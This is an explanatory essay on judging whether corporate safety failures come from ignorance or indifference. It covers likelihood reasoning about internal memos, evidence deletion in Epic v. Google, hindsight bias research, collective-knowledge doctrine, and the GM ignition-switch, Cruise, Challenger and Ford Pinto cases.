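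Suppose the memo carries a reply from the vice-president in charge of the charger, saying that he has read it and the company will ship on Monday as planned. Indifferent managers would often be too careful or too busy to write this, so the chance of finding such a reply if they were indifferent might be only 30 per cent. If they did not foresee the fires, the chance is perhaps 1 per cent, since a manager might occasionally skim a memo, think it concerns a different charger and answer anyway. The reply is then 30 times as likely if the managers were indifferent as if they were ignorant, which raises the probability of indifference from 50 to about 97 per cent.

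The answered memo is less likely to be found under both explanations, but that doesn't weaken it as evidence, because only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. The result depends heavily on the smallest number, which is how often managers at this company answer memos they have not understood. If they do so five times in a hundred, the ratio falls to 6 and the probability to 86 per cent. The size of the firm matters too. Where a single engineer shares an office with the chief executive, the chance of an unanswered warning that the chief executive knew nothing about might be 10 per cent instead of 60, and the first memo alone would raise the probability of indifference to 90 per cent.

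Comparing only two explanations also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the vice-president may have weighed the risk fairly and accepted it. Suppose the investigator starts by giving ignorance, fair weighing and indifference a probability of one third each, and thinks a manager who had weighed the risk fairly would give such a reply 20 per cent of the time. The reply then lowers the probability of ignorance to 2 per cent, but leaves fair weighing at 39 per cent and indifference at 59. To tell those two apart, she needs to know more about the reply, such as whether he asked what a better switch would cost.

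Several documents can add up to a strong case, but only if they are independent. Ten independent unanswered memos with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each would have a combined ratio of about 58. If all ten repeat one test result, the last nine add almost nothing. Separate warnings from ten engineers to the same manager would add more, because the manager would find it hard to miss all of them.

### A few documents out of millions

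Lawyers choose which documents to put before a jury, and *Epic Games v. Google*, an antitrust case, gives an idea of how few get there. Epic, which makes the video game *Fortnite*, accused Google of unlawfully monopolising the distribution of apps on Android phones. Google handed over what its lawyers called a "massive corpus" of contracts, emails, presentations and data. The Northern District of California's *Order re Google's Renewed Motion for Judgment as Matter of Law* (2024) describes a trial with fifteen days of testimony, 45 witnesses and a little over 300 documents in evidence.

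A large firm also produces warnings about many harms that never happen. Suppose the charger company's engineers raise 2,000 possible hazards over ten years, and 40 of them injure somebody. After each injury, a lawyer can produce a memo that predicted it, while the other 1,960 memos stay in the files. The jury sees that the company had a warning and ignored it, but not that only one in fifty such warnings had come true when the manager read it.

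This is a good answer to the charge that the manager knew the chargers would burn, but not to the charge that he should have investigated. If the defect would cause six fires that do $2 million of damage each, a 2 per cent chance of it is an expected loss of $240,000. A $10,000 test is therefore well worth running, even though it will usually find nothing.

Selection also distorts the tone of the evidence. If employees at a conscientious company write something that sounds callous once in every 100,000 messages, a file of two million messages will contain about twenty such remarks. An investigator who reads one of them should ask how bad the worst of two million messages would look at a decent firm. Defence lawyers select too, and can no doubt find twenty messages that show concern for customers. They could also show the jury the 1,960 false alarms, but that would mean describing other ways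 in which the product might have hurt people, which few defendants want to do.

### Documents that no longer exist

Missing documents usually bias the record in the company's favour. Some contain confidential legal advice, some have been deleted, and some important conversations were never written down. In an experiment by the economist Kip Viscusi, mock jurors awarded higher punitive damages against companies that had done a cost-benefit analysis, which gives companies another reason not to put their thinking in writing.

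The Epic case involved all three problems. Google's employees used Google Chat, an internal messaging service that could delete messages automatically. According to Legal Dive, a trade publication, Epic pointed out that any administrator could have switched this setting off for everyone involved in the lawsuit. Judge James Donato remarked at a hearing in January 2023 that Google had instead let each employee who received a notice to preserve evidence decide which chats to keep. *Google Discovery Violations in Epic Games v. Google*, a collection of filings and transcripts, includes his remark and Google's defence. The company argued that it had taken reasonable steps, that the rules do not require perfection, and that Epic had not shown why the chats would contain anything missing from the emails and other records. It told reporters that the deleted messages were not substantive.

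Donato disagreed. After an evidentiary hearing, he found that Google had willfully failed to preserve relevant and substantive business communications. He considered the evidence that later emerged at trial even more troubling. Employees, including the chief executive, had improperly claimed attorney-client privilege to keep communications secret, and people throughout the company understood that they should discuss sensitive topics in ways that left no record.

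When a party destroys evidence, the usual remedy is to let the jury infer that the evidence would have hurt that party. For lost electronic records, American federal courts may give this "adverse inference" instruction only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of them. The Northern District of California's *Final Jury Instructions for Epic Trial* (2023) told jurors that they had seen evidence of chats "deleted with the intent to prevent their use in litigation", and allowed but did not require them to infer that the messages contained evidence unfavourable to Google.

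The jury found unanimously for Epic. Nobody outside the jury room can say how much the deleted chats contributed to the verdict, since Epic had plenty of other evidence. The *Amicus Brief* filed on appeal by the American Economic Liberties Project, an advocacy group, notes that Google dismissed the chats in a footnote as irrelevant to its legal arguments. Judge McKeown's opinion in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC* (2025) affirmed the verdict.

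Deletion can even reverse which explanation a memo supports. In the charger example with complete files, the memo turned up 90 per cent of the time if the managers were indifferent and 60 per cent if they were ignorant. Suppose indifferent managers destroy so many such memos that only 40 per cent survive, while ignorant managers have no reason to destroy them and lose 5 per cent by accident. Each calculation in the table starts from even odds between indifference and ignorance.

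| What the investigator finds | Chance if indifferent | Chance if ignorant | Likelihood ratio | Probability of indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo, complete files | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
| No memo, complete files | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 20% |
| Memo, after selective deletion | 36% | 57% | 0.63 | 39% |
| No memo, after selective deletion | 64% | 43% | 1.49 | 60% |

When a company's files are complete, the absence of any warning is strong evidence in the company's favour. Once managers delete records selectively, a surviving warning slightly favours the ignorance explanation, because a company with something to hide would probably have deleted it. An investigator therefore has to learn how a company keeps its records before interpreting them. Otherwise she will tend to think worst of the firms that write candidly and keep everything.

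An adverse inference does little to distinguish ignorance from indifference. The charger company's missing messages might have shown that a manager dismissed the danger, or that nobody had thought about old batteries at all, and either would be unfavourable at a trial for negligence. The circumstances of the deletion are more informative. If a rule adopted years before anyone was hurt erases every chat in the company after a fixed time, the deletion is weak evidence of what managers thought of battery fires. But a manager who erases one folder on the night of the first fire probably knew what was in it.

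### Reading a warning after the disaster

Even when the set of documents is complete and fairly chosen, the reader knows how things turned out, and the managers did not. People tend to judge an event more foreseeable once they know it happened, which is called hindsight bias. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 with short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who were told how an event had ended judged that ending more probable than people who were not told, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know.

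In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested the effect on a safety decision. They asked 76 Stanford undergraduates to consider a new drawbridge in Duluth. Ice or debris might lodge under the bridge in winter and flood the neighbours, unless the city paid $100,000 a year for an operator to watch the river and raise the bridge. A flood would do $1 million of damage, so the operator was worth hiring if the chance of a preventable flood was above 10 per cent a year.

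One group sat as a planning committee and decided whether to hire the operator. The others sat as jurors after the city had decided against it and a flood had damaged a bakery. They judged whether the chance of a flood, on the information available at the time, had been high enough to require an operator. Both groups heard practically the same testimony and read the same warning memo, in which the city's disaster commission listed car accidents, boat collisions and flooding among the dangers of the bridge and recommended considering a winter operator.

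Only 24 per cent of the planners who read the memo before the flood wanted to hire the operator, but 57 per cent of the jurors who read the same memo afterwards held the city liable for not having done so. The judge had warned some of the jurors about hindsight and asked them to imagine how events might have turned out differently. The warning made almost no difference, as 56 per cent of the jurors who heard it held the city liable, compared with 58 per cent of those who did not.

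The participants were students who decided alone, and the jurors were not instructed on the burden of proof, an instruction that might have made them more cautious. Some may also have decided on liability first and then picked a probability to match. Among those who thought the operator necessary, the average estimate was about 18 per cent in hindsight and 16 per cent in foresight, a small gap. Still, a difference of 33 percentage points is large, and these features of the design probably do not explain all of it.

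Some influence from the outcome is legitimate, however. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, treats outcomes as potentially useful evidence of how probable an event had been or how good a decision was, and criticises courts for handling them haphazardly. Suppose an expert thinks the yearly chance of a flood in Duluth is equally likely to be 5 per cent or 20 per cent. If there is a flood in the first winter, she should raise the probability of the higher figure to 80 per cent. She has learned something about the river, but the city did not have that information when it made its decision. The flood may justify asking whether the city missed earlier signs, but not assuming that it did.

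### How people judge an indifferent manager

A bad outcome also affects how people describe the state of mind behind it. In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a short story to consider. A vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and the environment is harmed. When asked, 82 per cent said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally.

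Other participants read the same story with "help" in place of "harm". The chairman again foresaw the effect and did not care, but this time 77 per cent said he had not helped the environment intentionally. A second experiment, in which a lieutenant sent soldiers into or out of the line of fire without caring what happened to them, had much the same result. Across both experiments, people gave the indifferent character an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame when he did harm and 1.4 for praise when he did good.

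The effect has held up well, at least for the original story. *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026) reports responses to that story from a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. This time 90.5 per cent said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, and only 7.5 per cent said he helped it intentionally. The size of the gap varied with gender, migration background and whether the respondent was a manager. *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect* (Rasouli Manesh) did not find the asymmetry among 416 Iranian students. That study used sixteen different stories with only 26 readers each, so it can't show whether the country or the stories made the difference. Its result is still a reason to be cautious about applying the effect to every jury and every kind of harm.

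Philosophers disagree about whether the respondents are making a mistake. The chairman's two answers may reveal slightly different attitudes, since most people think one ought to avoid harming the environment, and only someone who rejects or ignores that duty would say he did not care. On this reading, people use the word "intentionally" to express a real difference they notice in his character. That seems a reasonable defence of the ordinary use of the word, but it is less reassuring in court, where a finding that somebody meant to cause harm is more serious than a finding that he disregarded it.

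The chairman's knowledge is clear, but in most disputes over a company's safety record, what people knew is in question. Judgments of knowledge seem to shift in the same way. *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review of this research, reports that people more often judge the harmful executive than the helpful one to have known about the outcome, although the vice-president told both about it. A jury that reads an ambiguous memo after a death may therefore be too ready to conclude that the recipient understood it.

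Jurors also have trouble with the legal categories. In *Sorting Guilty Minds* (2011), Shen, Hoffman and colleagues tested the *Model Penal Code*'s levels of culpability on Americans recruited online. In one experiment, 201 people each read thirty three-sentence stories about a man named John who causes some harm. The middle sentence indicated his state of mind, for example that he was aware of a substantial risk that cyclists would hit the planks he had dropped. Participants had the definitions in front of them and chose the state of mind that fitted best.

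Participants who sorted stories about John into five mental states were right 78 per cent of the time when he acted purposely and 88 per cent when he was blameless, but only 50 per cent when he acted knowingly, 40 per cent when he was reckless and 48 per cent when he was negligent. Guessing would have given 20 per cent. Nine criminal law professors who checked the stories beforehand got 84 per cent right, so the stories were not hopelessly unclear. When other participants chose punishments, they treated knowing and reckless conduct differently in only six of the thirty situations, and in one of those they punished recklessness more; reading the definitions did not help.

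For companies, confusing reckless with negligent conduct matters more than confusing knowing with reckless conduct, since knowing and reckless conduct both involve foreseeing the harm. On average, people punished negligence less than knowing or reckless conduct, so as a group they noticed the difference. But individual readers failed to identify negligence about half the time, even when a sentence stated, in effect, that John had not noticed the risk.

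Actual jurors have an easier task in that they generally make a yes-or-no judgment instead of choosing among five categories, as *Contrasting Guilty Minds* points out. But their task is also harder because no witness tells them what the defendant was thinking, so they have to infer it from what he did and from whatever documents the lawyers have found. *The Language of Mens Rea*, a later study by some of the same researchers, examined how sensitive jurors are to the wording of the definitions and identified recklessness as a category people found especially difficult.

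### Reading the whole file

Investigators can correct for some of these problems by drawing 300 of the charger company's 2,000 warnings at random, instead of starting from the memo that predicted the disaster. About six of those should concern hazards that later hurt somebody. The rest show how alarming an ordinary warning sounded, how often managers replied and how often a reply showed that they had misread it. The worked example had to use invented figures for these. If most of the sampled memos use words like "catastrophic", the word means little in the battery memo, but if almost none do, the manager had more reason to stop and read it.

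Next, investigators need to establish what each decision-maker had received by the date of each decision. A pattern looks obvious in a file of ten years of memos, although no one may have held more than two of them at once. Outside engineers can then read the record as it stood on a given date, mixed with records of hazards that came to nothing, and pick out the warnings they would have followed up. This puts them roughly in the position of the Duluth planners. If most of the engineers choose the battery memo, it stood out at the time. The method works badly for famous disasters because the engineers will recognise the product and know what happened.

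Investigators should compare the warnings that managers acted on with the ones they did not. Suppose the company followed up 70 per cent of the warnings about faults that would have cost it money in warranty claims, but only 10 per cent of the warnings about fires in customers' homes. If the warnings were about equally credible and the faults cost about the same to investigate, a general failure to read memos can't explain the gap. The gap suggests that managers gave customers' losses less weight than the company's. If the company followed up 10 per cent of both kinds, disorganisation is a better explanation.

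Neither side's lawyers have much reason to commission a sample that might weaken their case, so a regulator or court-appointed expert would usually have to do it. A sample also has the same gaps as the file it comes from, so before drawing one, investigators should find out which channels managers used for their most sensitive conversations and whether the company kept those records.

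## What a company knows when its employees know different things

Even a complete and fairly sampled file may show that nobody at a company knew enough to be alarmed. Suppose an engineer at the charger company knows that the cut-off switch sticks when the battery is old, and a clerk in the claims department knows that eleven customers have reported fires at night. The engineer has never heard of the fires, and the clerk assumes they happen because people leave their chargers under blankets. Together, the two know enough to foresee another fire, and either would raise the alarm if they had the other's information.

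Warnings can fail to reach the top of a firm even when nobody hides them. If a warning must pass through five offices, and each office passes on 80 per cent of the warnings it gets, only about a third will reach the top. The losses are not random, either. Halabi (2016), in *Collective Corporate Knowledge and the Federal False Claims Act*, points out that firms shape their channels of information to cut costs and exploit opportunities, and that in doing so they may lose facts that would have made a product safer.

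### Adding up what employees know

Most American courts decide what a company knew by looking for an employee who knew it. Under this rule, called respondeat superior, a company is responsible for what its employees do and know in the course of their work. A prosecutor trying to show that the charger company knew old batteries were causing the fires would have to find one employee who had made the connection. Some courts have gone further and held that a company knows the sum of what its employees know, an idea called collective knowledge.

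The leading case is *United States of America v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987). American banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer named James McDonough handed a teller several cheques, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in notes. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, after it had received a grand jury subpoena. At trial, the judge told the jury that if one employee knew one facet of the reporting rule, a second knew another and a third knew the rest, "the bank knows them all". The bank objected that this would let a jury convict it merely for negligently running a poor communications network. The appeal court rejected the objection. Judge Bownes wrote that the instruction was necessary because large companies divide knowledge into compartments and should not be able to plead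 innocence on the ground that no individual grasped the whole.

The crime required willfulness as well as knowledge. The trial judge allowed the jury to find willfulness either in one employee's deliberate failure to file a report or in "flagrant organizational indifference". For the latter, she told jurors to consider what the bank had done to teach its staff the law and to check that they followed it. This is a useful way to think about indifference in an institution because it relies on what the bank did rather than on what anyone felt.

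The case is a weaker precedent for collective knowledge than its reputation suggests. A former teller testified that the head teller, Patricia Murphy, knew McDonough's withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to report him because he was "a good customer". If so, one person knew all the relevant facts. The jury nevertheless acquitted Murphy, McDonough and another head teller, and convicted only the bank.

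Collective intent goes further than collective knowledge. *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael, 2026) gives the example of an employee who certifies to a government agency that their company has no conflict of interest with a contractor. A colleague knows of a conflict but has never heard of the certificate. Collective knowledge implies that the company knew about both the certificate and the conflict, while collective intent implies that it lied, even though no employee did.

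Courts resist this last step for good reasons. Combining what two employees know can establish a fact that neither knew alone, but it can't establish an intent to deceive if both were honest. Allowing that inference would also make it easier to convict a company of fraud than to convict any person of it, and would treat careless filing as fraud.

The D.C. Circuit (2009), a federal appeal court in Washington, took this view when cigarette makers appealed against a ruling that they had defrauded smokers. The judges were "dubious of the legal soundness" of collective intent and looked for guilty intent in specific employees. They upheld the ruling anyway, because the trial judge could infer what the executives knew. If a company's research repeatedly shows that smoking is addictive, its employees acknowledge this in internal memos, and its chief executive then publicly denies it, a court may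 infer that the chief executive meant to deceive, even without proof that the memos reached him. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2010), Altria Group asked the Supreme Court whether a company can intend fraud if no individual did, and the justices declined to hear *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States* (2010).

The inference works well for something that people throughout a firm discussed for decades, but it doesn't help with the charger company, where only two people held the relevant facts and neither had both. In 2010 the same court also refused to let jurors pool employees' knowledge in a civil case about false claims for government money. Halabi defends pooling in such cases, but would let a company escape liability by proving mere negligence or mistake.

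### What the firm's systems should have put together

*Functional Corporate Knowledge* (Diamantis, 2019) opens with the example of someone who has just received $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96. They have all the information needed to say whether they have five dollars, but they do not know until they add the amounts and get $4.94. Respondeat superior treats a company as ignorant of any conclusion its employees have not drawn, while the collective knowledge doctrine risks treating it as logically omniscient, as if it knew everything that follows from the information its employees hold.

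Diamantis proposes that a company should count as knowing whatever any employee knows at work, plus whatever follows from the employees' combined knowledge, as long as the inference is not too distant. An inference is more distant the more effort it takes, meaning what it would cost this particular company to run a system that put some employee in a position to draw the conclusion. It is less distant the more obvious it is, which depends on how many comparable companies have systems that would have drawn it. To keep this standard stricter than negligence, Diamantis requires that the effort be relatively small and that a large majority of comparable companies, not just more than half, have such systems. A summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Toward More Efficient Corporate Knowledge*, specifies that the employee must have sufficient authority, since a claims clerk who draws the conclusion may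 have nobody to report it to.

Suppose the charger company could have used a shared spreadsheet to match its fire claims to its test results, as nine in ten of its rivals did. Diamantis would say the company knew that old batteries were causing fires. But if the records were on paper in twelve countries, and hardly any rival had combined such records, Diamantis would say the company did not know.

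Comparing a company with its rivals creates a problem when a whole industry keeps its engineers and claims clerks apart. No company would then find the inference obvious, so the test would attribute the least knowledge to companies in the most careless industries. Diamantis replies that regulators can raise an industry's standards, which will make the legal test stricter, but that helps only later victims. The proposal also leaves courts and policymakers to decide how distant is too distant.

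The test can also treat a company as knowing something that no person knew. Diamantis accepts this and compares it with willful blindness, which courts also count as knowledge. But every employee of the charger company might have been horrified to learn about the batteries. The test may be a fair way to decide whom to punish, but it does not settle whether ignorance or indifference explains the failure, because it identifies a kind of ignorance without explaining why the company had no spreadsheet. Attempts to measure corporate knowledge formally, such as Perrier's (2025) proposed quantitative framework, have the same limitation.

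### American prosecutors step back

Recent US policy has moved in the opposite direction. In June 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, said prosecutors of foreign bribery should focus on individual misconduct, not collective knowledge. That December, he and the deputy attorney general, Todd Blanche, said prosecutors should generally pursue a company only when they also have enough evidence to charge an individual.

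Nyquist and colleagues, who are defence lawyers, welcome this but doubt that it changes much, because courts seldom accepted the broader theories. In a case against PG&E over pipeline safety, prosecutors told the grand jury that the company could act willfully through its employees collectively, and in 2015 a judge let the indictment stand. But the same court later told the trial jury that it had to find that a particular employee had acted willfully. The lawyers also warn companies against relaxing, since courts are reluctant to protect a firm that deliberately keeps its employees from sharing what they know.

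The policy has a decent rationale, because a corporate conviction hurts shareholders and employees, which is hard to justify if nobody committed the crime. But it favours companies in which no one knows very much, and those tend to be the largest. It would also have put in doubt the prosecution of General Motors over its ignition switch, one of the best-known safety prosecutions of the last twenty years, because prosecutors never charged any of the company's employees.

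### The General Motors ignition switch

In 2015 GM accepted as true a statement of facts that the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York attached to its *Verified Complaint* (2015). According to the statement, GM specified in March 2001 that turning the key in a new ignition switch from "Run" to "Accessory" must require at least 15 newton-centimetres of torque, so that a knock would not turn off the engine. The supplier's tests repeatedly showed less. The engineer in charge was "tired of the switch from hell" and did not want to delay production or risk electrical trouble by strengthening the switch, so he told the supplier to carry on. GM put the switch into the Saturn Ion in 2002 and the Chevrolet Cobalt in 2004.

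Customers soon complained that their engines cut out while they were driving. In June 2005 two safety executives drove a Cobalt and found that a driver's knee could easily switch it off. GM publicly acknowledged that this could happen in rare cases, advised drivers to take unnecessary items off their key rings, and told a newspaper that it did not consider the fault a safety issue.

Under that classification, GM's engineers treated the stalls as an inconvenience to customers, since a driver could still steer and brake, though without power assistance, so a repair had to justify its cost. GM closed the first of six engineering inquiries in March 2005 after rejecting a stronger switch and a redesigned key as not "an acceptable business case". The Cobalt's performance manager disagreed. He thought that suddenly losing power steering and power brakes might be dangerous, and that GM should fix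 the fault whatever it cost. In a second inquiry, engineers decided to change the slot in the key's head to a hole, then dropped the idea. GM later admitted that it had turned down an improvement to the key that would have prevented many of the stalls for less than a dollar a car.

Even the manager who dissented was not thinking about airbags. Turning the key out of "Run" also cut power to the airbags, so a driver whose car stalled and left the road could hit a tree without the airbags inflating. Other people at GM had designed the airbags to work this way. An inquiry GM later commissioned found that the engineers who classified the stalls had not understood how the car was built.

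In 2007, a Wisconsin state trooper investigating a crash that had killed two teenagers noted that the key was in "Accessory" and suggested that this was why the airbags had not opened. GM's lawyers had his report in their files that year, but the company's own investigators did not use it until much later. Under Diamantis's test, this is very strong evidence that the connection took little effort to make, since a police officer made it from one wrecked car and some documents. Whether it was also obvious would depend on how other carmakers tracked such crashes.

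By then GM had corrected the switch in new cars without telling the people who needed to know. In April 2006 an engineer ordered a stronger version but kept the old part number, so anyone looking up the part would think it had never changed. Investigators later noticed that airbags were failing in older Cobalts but not in newer ones, and could not work out why. They learned the reason in 2013 from an expert who had compared an old switch with a new one while working for the family of a woman who had died in a Cobalt.

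By the spring of 2012, some GM staff, including supervisors and lawyers, knew that the switch could disable airbags and that people had died in such crashes. Carmakers had to tell the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, within five working days of identifying a safety defect. GM took about 20 months. Its staff kept the matter "offline", outside the normal recall process, because they wanted answers ready for every question from the agency, the press and customers. Meanwhile, GM gave NHTSA two presentations about how well it handled recalls. It recalled about 700,000 cars in February 2014, and more than two million by March.

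GM acknowledged 15 deaths, one of which occurred after the spring of 2012. IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) reports at least 124 deaths, which matches the number of death claims that GM's compensation fund accepted.

### Two accounts of one record

After the recall, GM's board hired Anton Valukas, a lawyer at Jenner & Block and former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. His report, which GM released in June 2014, described departments that did not share what they knew and committees that passed the problem from one to another for a decade. Employees told him about the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agrees to a plan and leaves with no intention of carrying it out. Mary Barra, the chief executive, told staff that Valukas had found no conspiracy to hide the facts and no evidence that any employee had traded safety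 against cost.

Fifteen months later, GM admitted that it had failed to disclose a deadly defect and had misled customers about it. It forfeited $900 million under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file charges but drop them if the company keeps its promises. In the prosecutors' press release, *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*, one of the officials involved said GM had chosen not to improve the key "because of the cost".

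The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The engineers did reject repairs because of cost, but they thought they were weighing cost against convenience, so Barra's statement could also be literally true. The important question is whether they classified the stalls honestly. That is harder to believe because their own colleague had told them the classification was wrong, and because two safety executives had switched off a moving car with a knee.

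The accounts also cover different periods. Valukas had to explain more than ten years of inaction. The ignorance explanation fits many of the people involved for most of that time, but it fits much less well for the last 20 months or so, which are all that the criminal charges concern. The law also influenced the wording. Congress had set no criminal penalty for failing to report a defect, so prosecutors had to charge some other crime, such as fraud or concealment, and had reason to describe the delay as a scheme. A company facing lawsuits would rather look incompetent than callous, because callousness leads to punitive damages.

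Neither account was tested at trial. GM signed its admissions to avoid one and promised never to contradict them. Prosecutors addressed the agreement to Valukas, who was by then one of GM's lawyers in the criminal case. His role is a good reason to be wary of his conclusions, but a weaker reason to doubt his chronology. Prosecutors praised GM's internal investigation as "swift and robust" and gave the company credit for handing over what it found.

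Some of the most telling evidence is that GM dealers went on selling used cars with the faulty switch until about the spring of 2013, and that GM certified that the cars' ignition systems and keys had passed a safety check. Each sale was a new decision, and stopping the sales would have cost far less than a recall. But the sales are evidence of indifference only if the people who knew about the airbags also knew about the sales and could have stopped them.

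### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

A similar pair of accounts exists for Cruise, a robotaxi company in which GM held a majority stake. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

Cruise staff met regulators the next day and played, or tried to play, a video of the crash, but did not mention the dragging aloud. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before those meetings. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It found that staff had meant to show the dragging through the video rather than describe it, although a bad internet connection interfered with the video in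 some meetings. It concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead.

In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. Its written report to NHTSA had left out the dragging. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000, again under a deferred prosecution agreement.

Knowledge was scattered at GM in 2005, but plenty of people at Cruise knew the crucial fact, and the company still failed to report it. Quinn Emanuel was looking for a plan to deceive, and much of its evidence came from interviews with the people who would have made the plan. Prosecutors could start from a document that obviously left out the crucial fact. Cruise's admission goes further than the law firm did, because the offence requires an intent to influence the investigation. But it is weaker evidence than a verdict would have been, since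 $500,000 was a small amount to pay to avoid a trial. In both cases, the inquiry the company paid for seems more reliable about who knew what, and when, than about why they acted as they did.

### Damage that came to look normal

People may also see the signs of danger, discuss them openly and gradually come to regard them as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave this explanation for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it.

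In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed the safety rules. She had expected to find that they broke them to keep to a schedule. Engineers first found a damaged O-ring in 1981, although the design did not allow for any damage. They studied it, calculated that the ring could survive considerably worse, noted that a second ring sat behind it, and formally accepted the risk. When later flights came back with more damage, they repeated the process, and each accepted case became the standard for judging the next. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

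She combined it with what she called structural secrecy, meaning that the way an organisation divides its work and passes on information can keep people from seeing the whole, even if nobody is hiding anything. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching in the cold. They had worked mainly from flights with damaged rings, some of which had taken place in warm weather. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster later added the undamaged flights, using data that NASA and Thiokol already had before the launch. All four launches at 63°F or below had damaged rings, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest launches would all be among the seven with damage was about one in 300.

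In Vaughan's account, the engineers knew about the damage and cared about the crew, but their idea of an acceptable risk had drifted, so neither ignorance nor indifference explains the failure very well. Much the same could be true of GM's engineers before 2012. Once they had classified stalling as a matter of convenience, each new complaint was another case of a problem they had already assessed.

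The sociologist Charles Perrow objected that explanations of this kind replace power with culture. The events of the evening before the launch support him. Thiokol's engineers did not find the situation normal and said so, NASA managers challenged them, and Thiokol's managers overruled them after one told another to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Vaughan replied, in effect, that even this dispute followed NASA's usual rules, which required numerical proof that the engineers could not supply. Her theory fits the five years before that evening better than it fits the evening itself.

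People do not usually hide what they consider normal, so investigators can also look for signs of normalization in how openly a problem was handled. NASA's engineers wrote up the O-ring damage and presented it at formal reviews. In 2012, GM's staff kept the switch out of the formal process, which suggests they no longer thought of it as routine.

### When a culture is a choice

A manager who joins a company after its standards have drifted may be blameless, but somebody may still have chosen the conditions that caused the drift. The clearest case is an organisation that has already had a warning about its culture. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth because foam had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had struck earlier shuttles, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. The investigators, with Vaughan's help, found much the same pattern as before Challenger.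 Drift is harder to excuse the second time, when the leaders could have read a detailed public account of the first.

In the early 1960s, GM's president seemed unaware that the Chevrolet Corvair was prone to spin off the road, although the motoring press had written about it and customers had sued. Jennings and Trautman argue in *Ethical Culture and Legal Liability* that GM repeated this pattern many times, always asking "Who knew?" Their examples come from GM's worst moments, and any company that sells cars for a century will have some. But a board that hears the same excuse after several scandals has reason to ask why nobody knew about the problems each time.

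Written rules are better evidence of a choice than history is. A GM training presentation from 2008, which NHTSA made public in 2014, told employees to avoid words such as "defect" and "safety" in their reports, and suggested replacing "defect" with "does not perform to design". Some of this advice has an innocent reason, since lawyers read careless phrases to juries. But an engineer searching the files for safety defects would miss a report that followed it. Employees also told Valukas that they took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any. One engineer said he had been reluctant to press safety concerns because he thought GM had pushed his predecessor out for doing so. Executives decide whom to promote and whom to remove, even if perhaps none of them ever decided that people should keep quiet.

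An investigator can also look at which facts the company connected. Suppose the charger company matches every warranty claim to a batch of parts so that it can demand refunds from its suppliers. It has already paid for most of the system that would have connected the sticking switch to the fires, and adding the fire claims might take one employee a week. If nobody thought to add them, that was a failure of imagination. If the claims department asked to add them and a manager refused, the company's ignorance about the fires was partly that manager's decision.

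## Written trade-offs between safety and cost

Managers who reject a safety measure sometimes leave a written calculation that compares its cost with a price for the injuries it would prevent. The most famous example is a 1973 memo about fuel fires by two Ford employees, Grush and Saunby. Many people mistakenly remember it as Ford's decision to let drivers of its small car, the Pinto, burn because that was cheaper than fixing the car. But Ford did know that the Pinto had a weak fuel tank, and a jury that never saw the memo punished the company for selling the car anyway.

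### What the memo calculated

Mother Jones' *11 vs burn death* (1977) reproduces the memo's central figures. The last column multiplies them out.

| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| All benefits | | | $49.5 million |
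| Cars and light trucks modified | 12.5 million | $11 | $137.5 million |

On these figures, the change would have cost about 2.8 times what it was worth.

The table's heading refers to the "static rollover test" in a proposed federal standard. In that test, engineers slowly turn a crashed car onto its side and roof and measure how much fuel leaks out. The Pinto became notorious for a different failure, in which its tank burst when another car hit it from behind. The 12.5 million vehicles were roughly a year's sales by every manufacturer in the country, so Pintos made up a small part of the total. Ford prepared the analysis for the regulator, NHTSA, as an argument against the rule. The $200,000 was NHTSA's own estimate of what a road death cost society, not what Ford might pay in lawsuits. Ford had been selling the Pinto since 1970, so a 1973 memo cannot explain the original design.

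*Pinto Madness*, Mark Dowie's 1977 article in Mother Jones, gave the public a different account, in which Ford had put off repairs for years because its cost-benefit analysis showed that they were not profitable. Teachers of business ethics adopted this account. A handout from AGSM, an Australian business school, prints the memo's figures and then adds, "On this analysis, Ford decided not to modify the Pinto." The $11 figure is also often given as the price of a safer Pinto tank, although in the memo it is the price of reducing leaks in rollovers.

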